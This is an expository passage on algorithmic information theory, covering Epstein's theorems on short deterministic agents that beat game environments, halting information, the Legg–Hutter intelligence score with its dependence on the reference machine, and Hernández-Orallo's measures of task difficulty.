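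For comparison, suppose the walk takes 5,000 turns. A written list of choices among four corridors needs 2 bits per turn, or 10,000 bits. If the minotaur takes his numbering from a record of a million coin tosses, a hero who simulates him needs a program of about a million bits. But such a record has almost no halting information, so the bound remains about 9 bits.

About one in 512 possible lists of choices leads to the ladder. A simple list, such as "always 1" or the digits of π in base 4, has no special relation to the minotaur's coin tosses, so it has about the same chance as any other. If we try several thousand simple lists, at least one will almost certainly work, though the hero can't learn from the theorem which one.

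A more cunning minotaur could run short programs and choose his numbering to defeat the lists they print. But some short programs take an extremely long time to finish, and he can't tell these from those that never finish. If he gives up after a fixed time, a hero with a slower program can still beat him. If no hero of up to 100 bits can win, the theorem implies that the labyrinth and the minotaur together have at least about 91 bits of halting information, up to the slack.

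### Why the last turn matters

Epstein (2022), in *22 Examples of Solution Compression via Derandomization*, adds the condition that the rooms of the labyrinth cannot be coloured black and white so that every corridor joins a black room to a white one. If they could, the hero would enter a room of the other colour at each turn. After an even number of turns he could only be in a room of the colour he started in, and the chance of 1/512 would not hold for the other rooms. That chance also requires that every room can be reached from every other.

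The hero needs the 9 bits to be in the goal room at the right time. If he only has to pass through it at some point, he needs almost no information. Even in the worst labyrinth, a random walk through n connected rooms visits all of them within about 4n³/27 turns on average, which is about 20 million turns for 512 rooms. The chance that he needs more than twice the average is at most one half, so in a game of 40 million turns he visits every room with probability at least one half, and −log w is at most 1. Epstein therefore obtains a deterministic hero who visits every room within about 8n³/27 turns and whose complexity is at most the halting information of the labyrinth, up to a logarithmic term.

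In another example, the environment holds a network of n points. At each turn the agent names a number that stands for a connection, and the environment merges the two points that connection joins, until only two points remain. The agent wins if the connections left between these two points form a minimum cut, which is a smallest set of connections whose removal would split the original network. An agent that chooses at random follows Karger's algorithm and wins with probability at least on the order of 1/n². A deterministic agent therefore needs about 2 log n bits, or 20 for a network of 1,024 points.

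### Games in which every winner is long

The halting information in the bound is necessary, as the set of all incompressible strings again shows. Suppose the agent's only move is to name a 1,000-bit string, and the environment halts only if the string is incompressible. An agent that tosses a coin for each bit wins more than half the time. But every deterministic winner needs close to 999 bits, and the environment's halting information accounts for the difference.

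*22 Examples* contains a similar construction with penalties. The agent names a number of up to m bits, and the penalty doubles for every bit by which a program can shorten that number. A random choice has an expected penalty of less than 1, but any number with a penalty of at most 2 has a complexity of at least m − 1. Epstein concludes that the penalty rule must have about m bits of halting information.

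He also proves a general result for games with penalties. If the environment is certain to end the game and a random agent has an expected total penalty below n, then some deterministic agent has a total penalty below 2n. Its complexity is at most K(p) plus the halting information of p, q and n, up to a logarithmic term. This holds because a random agent with an expected penalty below n must stay below 2n at least half the time, which adds at most one bit to the complexity bound.

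### The same method outside games

In the probabilistic method, mathematicians prove that an object exists by showing that a random choice produces it with positive probability. *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (Epstein, 2022) turns such proofs into bounds on complexity. If a simple distribution P produces a solution to a problem with probability at least w, then some solution has complexity at most K(P) − log w plus the halting information of the problem, up to a logarithmic term.

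For example, suppose we want to colour a network of 1,000 points with 100 colours so that connected points always differ, and each point has at most 10 connections. If we colour the points one after another at random, each avoids a conflict with probability at least 0.9, so the whole colouring succeeds with probability at least 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵². Some valid colouring can therefore be described in about 152 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the numbers of points and colours, unless the network shares a great deal of information with the halting problem. A list of 1,000 arbitrary colours takes about 6,640 bits. Epstein (2023) uses graph colouring as his standard example of this result in *How to Compress the Solution*.

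### A prior over agents

The theorem starts from a particular random agent, and its bound depends on which agent we choose. We can avoid this choice by averaging over all agents, as Solomonoff induction averages over all hypotheses.

A program for an agent may run forever without outputting its next action. Epstein therefore uses semi-agents, whose probabilities for the next action may sum to less than one. The missing probability is the chance that the agent freezes, in which case it does not win. Semi-agents generalize agents in the same way that semimeasures generalize probability distributions, and a program can again list all the lower-computable semi-agents.

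The prior chance of winning against q is

W(q) = Σ m(p) · Win(p, q)

where p runs over all lower-computable semi-agents, m(p) is the weight of p under the universal prior, which is 2^−K(p) up to a constant factor, and Win(p, q) is the chance that p beats q. In other words, if we generate a program for an agent by tossing coins and let it play against q, W(q) is its chance of winning, up to a constant factor. Epstein writes −log W(q), rounded up, as ξ(q). This has nothing to do with Hutter's ξ, which is a mixture of environments. AIXI weights environments by their complexity and looks for the best agent, whereas W(q) fixes the environment and weights the agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two ideas with a Solomonoff prior over whole universes (2025), each made up of a policy and an environment.

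The improved theorem says that if q is computable and deterministic, some deterministic agent beats it and has a complexity of at most

−log W(q) + I(q;H)

up to a logarithmic term. Only the halting information of q appears here, not that of the pair. The first part is also never larger than in the original bound, up to a constant, because each agent p alone contributes m(p) · Win(p, q) to the sum.

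Suppose the best single random agent has 100 bits and wins a quarter of its games. The original bound is then 102 bits. If there are also 2²⁰⁰ agents of 280 bits that always win, their combined contribution to W(q) is 2⁻⁸⁰, and the improved bound is 80 bits. But Epstein shows that the gap between the bounds can be large only in exotic environments. In any other environment, some random agent p has K(p) − log Win(p, q) close to −log W(q). The new bound is useful because it makes further results easier to prove.

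The proof applies the original theorem to the mixture of all semi-agents. This mixture is not computable, so Epstein approximates it and stops once the approximation's chance of winning is at least about half of W(q). He then has the approximation make arbitrary moves where it would otherwise freeze, which makes it a computable agent. Specifying the stopping point may take many bits, but the halting information term already covers them, as in the proof of the set theorem.

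The improved theorem resembles the coding theorem. Hu, Lu and Oliveira's *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* states the coding theorem for a single string that an algorithm samples with a given probability. For agents, winning against q replaces printing a particular string. Because many different agents can win, the improved theorem is about a set, and the halting information appears in it.

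A deterministic winner of complexity K contributes at least about 2⁻ᴷ to W(q), so every deterministic winner has complexity at least −log W(q), up to a constant. Together with the upper bound, this means that if q has little halting information, its simplest deterministic winner has complexity −log W(q), up to the slack.

### Many winners imply a short one

If an environment loses to many agents, it also loses to a much simpler one. Suppose 2¹⁵⁰ deterministic agents of at most 200 bits each beat q. Each contributes at least 2⁻²⁰⁰ to W(q), up to a constant factor, so W(q) is at least about 2⁻⁵⁰. By the improved theorem, q also loses to a deterministic agent whose complexity is about 50 bits plus the halting information of q.

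In general, if 2ᵐ agents of at most n bits win, then some agent of n − m bits also wins, with the same additional terms. This is the result about Magnus and the young players, without the dependence on running time. If the agents are random and each wins with probability w, the bound increases by −log w. For example, if each of the 2¹⁵⁰ agents wins one game in eight, then some deterministic agent of about 53 bits always wins.

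### How much a winner must share with the environment

A winning agent may contain a lot of information it doesn't need. A chess program of 10,000 bits might include a long list of openings that Magnus never plays. The information the chess program shares with Magnus is the number of bits by which knowing his program would shorten its description. If they share only 60 bits and Magnus is not exotic, Epstein's next result gives a winner of about 60 bits. Epstein and Betke had also proved a version of this, again with a term for running time.

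The result follows from the improved bound by rescaling the prior. Let the deterministic agents that beat q have a combined weight of 2⁻ˢ. A program given q can list these agents, because it eventually detects every win. It can multiply their weights by 2ˢ, since the new weights still sum to at most one. By dominance, the universal prior given q assigns each winner at least about 2ˢ times its original weight. Conditioning on q therefore shortens the description of every winner by at least s bits, up to the slack.

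The combined weight of these winners is part of W(q), so −log W(q) is at most s, up to a constant. If q is not exotic, the simplest winner therefore has at most about s bits. So every deterministic winner, however long, shares at least about as many bits with the environment as the simplest winner contains. In the labyrinth example, if neither the labyrinth nor the minotaur is exotic, any hero who is sure to end at the ladder must share about 9 bits with them, apart from the slack.

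For a random agent that wins with probability w, the bound on the complexity of the simplest deterministic winner is the sum of the information the agent shares with q, −log w, and the halting information of q. An agent can therefore share less information with the environment and rely more on luck, but a smaller w raises the bound. The hero who picks corridors at random shares almost no information with the minotaur and wins only one game in 512, so −log w adds 9 bits.

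### Trading bits for a better chance

A longer program can also improve the chance of winning without making it certain. Suppose a lock has a random 1,000-bit code and allows one attempt. An agent that guesses the entire code opens it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent with 990 bits of the code built in has to guess only the last 10, so its chance is 1 in 1,024. Each additional built-in bit doubles the chance, and an agent with all 1,000 bits is certain to open the lock.

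Epstein proves that a similar trade is possible in every game of this kind, even if the winning moves cannot be divided up like the code. Suppose a random agent p beats a deterministic environment q with probability w. For any whole number r smaller than −log w, there is a random agent that wins with probability greater than 2⁻ʳ and has a complexity of at most

K(p) − log w − r + K(r) + I(⟨p, q⟩;H)

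up to a logarithmic term. (The theorem as he states it leaves out K(p), but the proof includes it.)

The proof uses a version of the set theorem that gives a group of 2ʳ candidates, at least one of which wins. The description of the whole group is about r bits shorter than the bound for a single winner. The new agent stores this description and picks a candidate at random. In the labyrinth, a group of eight candidates takes about 6 bits to describe instead of 9, and a hero who picks one at random wins with probability at least 1/8. For numbers this small, the logarithmic terms can be larger than the saving, so using a group helps mainly when −log w is large.

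The same holds with the prior over agents. If r is below −log W(q), some random agent wins with probability greater than 2⁻ʳ. Its complexity is about −log W(q) − r, plus K(r) and a term for the halting information of q.

### Restricting the agents

The short winner in these theorems can be any program. In practice, we may want to consider only certain agents, such as players that use a particular strategy. Epstein and Betke allowed for this in 2011, and *Game Derandomization* does so again with what Epstein calls agent spaces.

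Let S be a set of deterministic agents that a program can list. If 2ᵏ agents in S, each with complexity below r, beat q, then some agent in S with complexity about r − k also beats q. The additional term is now the halting information of q and S together.

For example, let S contain the heroes who repeat a fixed cycle of 20 choices among four corridors. There are 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ such heroes, each with a complexity of at most about 40 bits. If one in 512 of them finds the ladder, there are 2³¹ winners, so one of them has a complexity of about 9 bits. Restricting the heroes to S adds almost nothing to this complexity because S is easy to describe.

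S may contain no simple winner if S itself has a lot of halting information. Suppose S contains only heroes who each replay an incompressible list of 1,000 choices. Each hero has a complexity of about 2,000 bits, so no winner is simple, even if half of the heroes in S win. This is consistent with the theorem because S has about 2,000 bits of halting information.

We can also restrict the sum to winners in S. Every winner in S then shares at least as much information with q and S as the simplest winner in S contains, apart from the halting information and the slack. Epstein introduced agent spaces to connect the unrestricted programs of algorithmic information theory with the narrow, computable classes of models that statisticians use. He leaves open whether there is a useful middle ground.

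## Random environments, time limits and games without an end

The theorem on short winners assumes that the environment is deterministic, that computing time is unlimited and that a win takes finitely many rounds. A weaker version holds if the environment is random. With a time limit, results exist only for some games and depend on an unproven assumption about circuits. The theorem fails for games that an agent wins by never losing.

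### When the environment tosses coins

In some random environments, no agent can be sure of winning. For example, if the environment halts in the first round with probability 1/4 and otherwise never halts, every agent wins a quarter of its games. The most we can ask is that a short deterministic agent wins about as often as a given random agent p.

Some deterministic agent always does at least as well as p. Playing p amounts to drawing a deterministic agent at random, so p's chance of winning is the average of theirs. To find a short one, Epstein proves that if p beats a random environment q with probability above 2⁻ˢ, some deterministic agent wins with probability above 2^−(s+1) and has a complexity of at most

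K(p) + 2s + I(⟨p, q⟩;H)

up to a logarithmic term.

The proof first reduces the game to a finite tree. A program lists histories that end in a win and gives each of the environment's replies a fraction no larger than its true probability. It stops when p's chance of winning in the tree exceeds 2⁻ˢ. Any agent's chance of winning in the tree is at most its chance in the real game. As in the proof of the set theorem, a tree that is not exotic is typical of some simple distribution over trees. We can restrict this distribution to trees in which p wins with probability above 2⁻ˢ.

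We now draw N deterministic agents from p and average their chances of winning in a given tree. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Nt²). Here t is 2^−(s+1), so N must be a multiple of 2²ˢ. Some list of that size then has an average above 2^−(s+1) in all but a tiny share of the trees, and therefore in any typical tree. At least one agent on the list does as well as the average, and specifying its position on the list takes about 2s bits.

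Suppose the minotaur now draws his numbering at random in every room. A hero who picks corridors at random still reaches the ladder with probability about 1/512. By Epstein's theorem, there is a deterministic hero of about 18 bits who reaches it with probability about 1/1,024.

A simpler count, which is not in Epstein's preprint, suggests that s bits are enough. The average chance of the agents drawn from p exceeds 2⁻ˢ, and no agent's chance exceeds 1. So the fraction of agents with a chance above 2^−(s+1) must itself exceed 2^−(s+1), since otherwise the average could not exceed 2⁻ˢ. A list of c · 2^(s+1) agents drawn from p therefore includes none of these agents with probability at most e⁻ᶜ. The rest of the proof uses only log N, so 2s becomes s, and the hero needs about 10 bits instead of 18. A multiplicative Chernoff bound, which is sharper than Hoeffding's inequality for small probabilities,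 gives the same result. For the deterministic agent to keep 99 per cent of p's chance instead of half, the list has to be 50 times as long, which adds about 6 bits.

### Environments that no program computes

The tree needs only lower estimates of the environment's probabilities, so the theorem also covers environments that a program can only approximate from below. Epstein extends the theorem to environments that no program can even approximate, each encoded as an infinite sequence of bits, α. The tree is still finite because every win takes finitely many moves, and a program can compute the tree from α, p and s.

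The bound then needs a measure of the information that two infinite sequences share. Epstein uses Levin's definition:

I(α:H) = log Σ m(x | α) · m(y | H) · 2^I(x:y)

The sum runs over all pairs of finite strings x and y, and I(x:y) is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together. The value is large if programs that read α and programs that read H tend to print strings with a lot in common. Since many sequences can encode the same environment, Epstein takes the smallest value they approach.

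A deterministic minotaur who takes his numbering from an infinite sequence of coin tosses almost certainly has infinite complexity, but he is unlikely to share more than a few bits of information with H, so the bound for the hero is still about 9 bits. If the minotaur reads his numbering from H instead, the halting information can be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no finite bound.

### The even–odds game

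In each round of the even–odds game, the environment secretly writes down a bit and the agent names one. The agent gains a point if the bits differ and loses a point if they match, and then the environment reveals its bit. The agent wins if it has at least √N points after N rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds it needs at least 100 points, so the bits must differ in at least 5,050 rounds.

An agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time, whatever the environment does, because the environment must choose its bit first. For large N, the agent's score approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √N, so it wins with probability about 0.159. Since −log 0.159 is only about 2.7, for any given deterministic environment there is a winning deterministic agent whose complexity is at most the environment's halting information, up to the slack. If the environment is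 random, a similarly short agent wins with probability above 1/6.5.

The short winning agent needs no feedback. The bound was the same in an earlier version of the game, where Epstein had the environment keep its bits secret throughout but let it choose each one in response to the agent's previous moves.

A higher target takes more bits. In a million rounds, √N is 1,000 points. Random guesses reach 10,000 points with probability about 2⁻⁷⁷, so the bound for this score is about 77 bits against an opponent that is not exotic. For a perfect score, it is a million bits.

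### An opponent that outguesses short agents

An opponent can defeat every short agent that moves within a time limit by simulating them all. Suppose it lists all programs of up to 1,000 bits and allows each one 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps per move. In every round it predicts the move that most of the remaining programs would make, and chooses its own bit to match. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the list, so an agent within both limits can win at most 1,000 rounds. After a million rounds, that agent has at most −998,000 points.

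Budinich and Fortnow's *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) uses this majority rule to show how many random bits a player needs in the even–odds game, which game theorists call matching pennies. If a player has only 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds, the opponent can list the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible strategies and gain at least 100 points on average. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends the result to players who choose among their strategies with unequal probabilities.

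The opponent in our example still loses to a short agent. The opponent's program is short because it contains only the majority rule and the two limits. An agent can include that program, compute the opponent's next bit and choose the opposite bit. On a sensible reference machine, this agent is far shorter than 1,000 bits, and it wins every round. It is not on the list because simulating all the listed programs before each move takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

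Like the minotaur who runs short programs, the opponent gains nothing by raising its time limit unless the limit is exotic. To give every answering program of up to 1,000 bits enough time, the limit would have to be so large that a program could use it to work out which of these programs halt. The limit would therefore give the opponent about 1,000 bits of halting information.

### Other repeated games

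Epstein extends the even-odds result to other zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that chooses at random wins, draws or loses each round with probability 1/3. The variance of its score per round is 2/3, so after N rounds it has a one-in-three chance of being more than about 0.35 · √N points ahead. Some deterministic agent can therefore gain more than 35 points in 10,000 rounds. Its complexity is at most the halting information of the opponent and the game, plus the bits needed to specify the number of actions.

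Epstein states this result for every zero-sum game, but his proof assumes that random play has an average score of zero and the same variance whatever the opponent does. This holds for rock-paper-scissors but not for many other games. If each round of rock-paper-scissors also transferred a point from the agent to its opponent, the game would still be zero-sum, but no agent could finish above zero.

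### Winners that are quick to compute

Under a time limit, the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. For agents, Epstein requires a program that prints the agent in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of N steps. The agent must also answer in time proportional to the length of its input.

His theorem assumes that some yes-or-no problem takes at most exponential time to solve but has no circuits of much less than exponential size. This must hold even if the circuits contain special gates that answer, in one step, questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y …". Nobody has proved this assumption. If it is true, then for any deterministic opponent that runs in polynomial time, there is an agent that scores √N in the even–odds game and has a time-bounded complexity of

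O(log N)

plus a constant that depends on the opponent. The same bound holds for the corresponding score in other repeated zero-sum games, with the restriction to fair games described above.

The logarithm comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long list of bits that a limited test cannot distinguish from coin tosses. Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator that produces N bits from a seed of only C · log N bits, for some constant C. A weaker form of the assumption, without the special gates, implies that this generator exists.

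Suppose the agent takes its moves from the generator's output. Playing these moves against the opponent and checking whether they win is a test that runs in polynomial time. About 15.9 per cent of random lists of moves pass this test, so nearly the same share of the generator's outputs must pass it. At least one seed therefore produces a winning list. For a million rounds, the list has a million bits, while the seed's length is a constant times 20 bits.

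The constant in Epstein's bound matters because it can be as large as the opponent's program. An agent of that length could simulate the opponent in advance, store the opposite bits and win every round, so no assumption about circuits would be needed. The generator argument avoids this weakness because the seed's length depends on the opponent's running time, not on the length of its program. If the opponent reads its bits from a record of a million coin tosses, a simulation needs about a million bits, but the seed does not get longer.

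Epstein gets his version from a time-bounded set theorem, which he proved in an earlier preprint using a result by Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow. Let L be a set of strings for which a program can check membership in polynomial time. If a fast random process produces a member of L of length N with probability δ, then some member of that length has time-bounded complexity at most −log δ + O(log N). This bound has no halting-information term. The theorem also covers values of δ so small that an ordinary generator's error could exceed them.

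The set theorem needs a set of strings for each length N, and a single fast program that checks them all. A repeated game provides such sets because we can play it for any number of rounds. A single labyrinth isn't enough, so we would need an endless series of labyrinths and minotaurs. Rooms with different numbers of doors would also make the lists of choices differ in length. Epstein therefore has no time-bounded theorem for arbitrary games.

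Even for single strings, time limits make such results hard to prove. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) points out that the proof of the coding theorem relies on unlimited time, and that nobody knows how to adapt it to deterministic programs with a time limit. Some results for programs that may toss coins need no unproven assumption, but *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) describes the earlier ones as only partial progress, because they allow exponential time and their bounds are not the best possible.

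### Games won by never losing

In the last kind of game, the environment can declare at any time that the agent has lost, and the agent wins if this never happens. Epstein constructs a computable environment of this kind that an agent can beat by tossing coins, although no computable deterministic agent can beat it.

In each round the agent names a bit, and the environment replies 0 if the game continues. After round n, the environment checks every prefix z of the agent's moves. It runs all programs that are more than d bits shorter than z, where d is a fixed number, for n steps each. If one of them prints z, the agent loses. Each check involves finitely many programs and steps, so the environment is computable.

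An agent that chooses its moves by tossing coins can lose only if they begin with a string z whose complexity is more than d bits below its length. The chance of tossing a particular string z of this kind is less than 2⁻ᵈ · 2^−K(z). Because programs are self-delimiting, the numbers 2^−K(z) sum to at most one over all strings. The agent's chance of ever losing is therefore below 2⁻ᵈ. With d = 10, it wins with probability above 99.9 per cent.

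Suppose a deterministic agent has a 100-bit program. The environment always replies 0, so the agent's moves follow a fixed sequence. A program can print the first n moves using the agent's 100 bits and about 2 log n bits to specify n. For n = 125, that is about 114 bits, ignoring a constant, which is 11 bits shorter than the list of moves. The agent loses once the environment has run this program for long enough. If the program takes a trillion steps, the agent loses only after a trillion rounds, but it always loses eventually. An agent with a longer program also loses, but only after its list of moves has grown longer.

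No computable player can win. Epstein writes this of all deterministic players, but a player who reads an endless record of coin tosses is also deterministic and will probably win. The winning sequences are all Martin-Löf random, meaning they pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind. *The random members of a Π⁰₁ class* (2016) restates a theorem of Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when the complexity of its first n bits never falls more than a constant below n.

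The failure occurs even in a simple environment, one with a short program and therefore little halting information. The proof for finite games collects lists of moves that already contain a complete win. It does not carry over to endless games, because no finite list of moves contains a complete win and a program can recognise only losses.

If the agent had to survive only N rounds, a short program could again win. It could search through all lists of N bits and play the first one that this environment would accept. The program only has to contain N, d and the rules of the game. It survives because its search takes far longer than the N steps that the environment spends on each program. Such a program exists for every N, but none of them survives forever.

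Discounting also makes an endless game effectively finite. Budinich and Fortnow use this in infinitely repeated matching pennies, where a discount factor of 0.95 per round makes all the rounds after about the 150th worth less than 0.01 points in total.

Epstein suggests that additional assumptions might lead to a theorem for endless games. It is enough to assume that only one sequence of moves wins. Miyabe and Takemura, in *Derandomization in Game-Theoretic Probability*, recall a 1956 result that if a random algorithm produces a particular infinite sequence with positive probability, that sequence is computable. Suppose a computable random agent produces the winning sequence with probability 0.3. Some beginning of the sequence then has a probability below 0.6. A program can store this beginning and extend it bit by bit, always choosing the continuation whose probability is more than half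 that of the stored beginning. The correct continuation always has a probability of at least 0.3, which leaves less than half for the other one.

The same holds if there are only countably many winning sequences, because at least one of them must have positive probability. In Epstein's counterexample there are uncountably many, and an agent that tosses coins has zero probability of producing any particular one. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019) notes that a random algorithm can have a positive probability of producing some member of a large set of sequences, even when its probability of producing any given member is zero.

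In some endless games, even random agents lose with probability one. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, call a set of sequences negligible if no random algorithm produces a member with positive probability. In one such game, the environment asks every question of arithmetic in turn, and the agent loses if the environment ever derives a contradiction from the axioms and the agent's answers. An agent that always gives the true answer wins. But by Levin's theorem on consistent answers, an agent that never loses must produce more and more information about a sequence related to Ω. The probability that a computable random agent does so shrinks towards zero, so the set of winning answer sequences is negligible.

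## Scoring agents by environments and environments by agents

The theorems on short winners take one environment at a time. To compare agents in general, we have to combine their results from many environments into one number. Legg and Hutter do this with the universal prior over environments. Their measure of an agent p, the Legg–Hutter score, is

Υ(p) = Σ 2^−K(q) · V(p, q)

Here q runs over all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and V(p, q) is the expected total reward of p in q. AIXI has the highest possible score.

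### A toy score

Suppose there are only three environments, and the agent acts by pressing button 0 or button 1.

- The steady environment has 3 bits. In round k it pays 2⁻ᵏ if the agent presses 1.
- The alternating environment has 4 bits. From round 2 on, it pays 2⁻ᵏ if the agent presses a different button from the one before.
- The chess environment has 10 bits (real chess would need many more). The agent enters its moves with the buttons and gets a reward of 1 if it wins.

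A simple learner starts by pressing 0, 1 and 1. If the third press earns a reward, it keeps pressing 1, and otherwise it alternates from then on. In the steady environment it earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. In the alternating one it earns 1/4 in round 2, nothing in round 3 and 1/8 in all later rounds together, for a total of 3/8. It always loses at chess and earns nothing there, so its score is 1/8 · 1/2 + 1/16 · 3/8, or about 0.086.

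A specialist wins every game of chess but presses 0 forever in the other two environments. Its score is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so the learner scores 88 times as high. Legg and Hutter make the same comparison between IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and an agent that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation.

The table agent can't solve the alternating environment because it doesn't relate an action to the previous one. An agent with a longer memory can, but it may still fail on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k pays 2^−(k+4), climbing pays nothing, and sliding down in round k after climbing in the previous round pays 2⁻ᵏ. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but only an agent that plans ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter expect each of these improvements to raise the agent's score.

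### Why the weights follow complexity

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter's average is therefore not uniform, which is also their answer to critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems.

They choose weights that reward agents for using Occam's razor. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Preferring the simpler rule can fail in a particular case. In another example, a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time, and you get each note if you say yes. After a dozen rounds the intelligent answer is clearly yes, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who says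 no then survives by luck. The score therefore has to average over environments, with more weight on the simple ones.

Legg and Hutter reject the alternative of giving more weight to easy environments, meaning those with a simple good solution. Their reason is that Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about its environment, and a hypothesis describes the whole environment, including parts that don't affect the reward. If each environment had a weight of 2 to the power of minus its difficulty, the weights would also have an infinite sum, because the agent that always presses 1 is optimal in infinitely many environments, and the weight of each of these would be at least some fixed positive number.

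### How far the reference machine can move the score

The toy ranking reverses on a reference machine where the program "1" runs the chess environment and every old program needs four extra zeros in front. The weights of the steady and alternating environments fall to 1/128 and 1/256, so the learner scores about 0.005, while the specialist scores 1/2. No weight falls by more than a factor of 16, which would add only four bits to a bound on prediction errors but is enough to change which agent ranks higher here.

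Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. They suggest admitting only simple machines, and expect switching between these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter show that without such a restriction, a machine can be chosen on which AIXI scores close to zero. They take AIXI with any given prior and build a heaven-and-hell environment in which only AIXI's first action leads to hell. They then choose a new machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. Making the old programs ten bits longer leaves 1/1,024 of the weight for everything else, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

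They also keep the score fixed and change AIXI's prior. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI comes as close as we like to the lowest score any agent can get. For every computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its score is almost the highest possible.

The environments used to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal also affect the score. If two deterministic agents act differently after some history both can reach, then for either agent there is a machine that ranks it first, because the machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that rewards that agent's choice. Without a judgement about which machines are reasonable, the score doesn't order any such pair.

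On any fixed machine, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the early rounds in a table. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rounds after the 90th contribute less than one per cent of the maximum score. If the environment has two possible replies per round, a table for 90 rounds lists about 10²⁷ actions. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would count as intelligent, because they care about what an agent achieves and treat efficiency as a separate matter.

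### A scale that ends in AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg–Hutter score to give informal terms some formal grounding. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to do much better across virtually all domains of human interest. As a rough minimum, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Both lie on a continuum of scores with AIXI at the top, so the report doesn't specify an exact score for either.

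They say they don't use the score literally. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method, or given the same training data if it is compared with the finished model. Even then, a specialised system may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is only guaranteed to win eventually, as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

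The authors consider scoring agents only on tasks that interest humans. This would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so a softer option is to give other tasks less weight, for example through the choice of reference machine. They concede that this choice may matter in practice. I think it matters more than their continuum suggests, because a system that beats human experts at everything people care about outscores them only if the reference machine gives those tasks enough weight.

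### Difficulty as the length of the simplest solution

We can also use agents to score an environment. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) defines an environment's difficulty as the complexity of the simplest agent that earns the highest possible reward in a given number of rounds. He notes that this definition can mislead if a much simpler agent does nearly as well. In his example, the best agent has a complexity of 30, but others with a complexity of 14 earn almost the same reward.

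Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, therefore adds a tolerance ε. An agent is acceptable if its expected result, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − ε, and a task's difficulty is the length of the shortest acceptable agent. One of his examples is a test that researchers have given to dolphins and sea lions, in which the animal has to choose the board with fewer dots. A program can count the dots, or it can pick random points on each board and choose the board where fewer of them land on a dot. The second method makes mistakes because the dots vary in size. It is right 57.5 per cent of the time with one point per board, 74.6 per cent with 10, about 85 per cent with 50 and about 87 per cent with 100. Many studies count 80 per cent as success, which is a tolerance of 0.2, so the method is acceptable with 50 points but not with 10.

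Hernández-Orallo's second version applies Levin complexity to agents. It adds the logarithm of the expected number of computing steps to the agent's length, and takes the smallest total among acceptable agents. Going from 50 to 100 random points roughly doubles the steps and so adds about one bit. In a reaction-time test, an agent that checks for the signal a million times a second takes up to 100,000 times as many steps as one that checks ten times a second, a difference of up to 17 bits. The agents can sleep between checks, and he doesn't count the time they spend asleep.

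### Difficulty and the prior chance of winning

In a game that ends when the agent wins, the difficulty at zero tolerance is the complexity of the simplest agent that is certain to win. If the environment is computable, deterministic and not exotic, this complexity is close to −log W(q) by Epstein's theorem, where W(q) is the prior chance of winning.

The two measures can differ when the tolerance is above zero. In the labyrinth with 512 rooms, the hero who picks corridors at random wins one game in 512. The difficulty is close to zero if that win rate is acceptable, but about 9 bits if the hero must be certain to win. W(q) needs no such threshold because it counts every agent in proportion to its chance of winning.

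Hernández-Orallo's 2013 paper also considers a quantity closely related to W(q). It is the probability that at least one agent in a sample from a chosen distribution comes near the best possible reward. This probability equals W(q), up to a constant factor, if the distribution is the universal prior, the sample is a single agent, and the game is between deterministic players and has only wins and losses.

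The link with W(q) no longer holds once running time is added, because neither W(q) nor Epstein's bound includes computing steps. The short winning agent may be far too slow to have a low total.

### Complex but easy, simple but hard

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes an environment whose reward in each round equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. Suppose this environment also shows the agent one bit per round from a record of a million coin tosses. The environment's complexity rises to about a million bits, but the agent that always chooses 1 is still optimal.

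Hernández-Orallo gives an example in which the agent does have to use its observations. The environment shows an incompressible sequence of bits and rewards the agent for repeating each one. After a million rounds, the list of correct actions has a complexity of about a million bits. The policy "repeat the last bit" has very low complexity, which is one reason he measures policies instead of lists of actions.

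It is harder to find a simple environment with a complex solution. Hernández-Orallo proves that over t rounds, the difficulty of a computable deterministic environment is at most its complexity plus K(t), up to a constant, again because an agent can contain and simulate the environment. If we ignore computation time, a simple environment of this kind is therefore never hard when the number of rounds is easy to describe.

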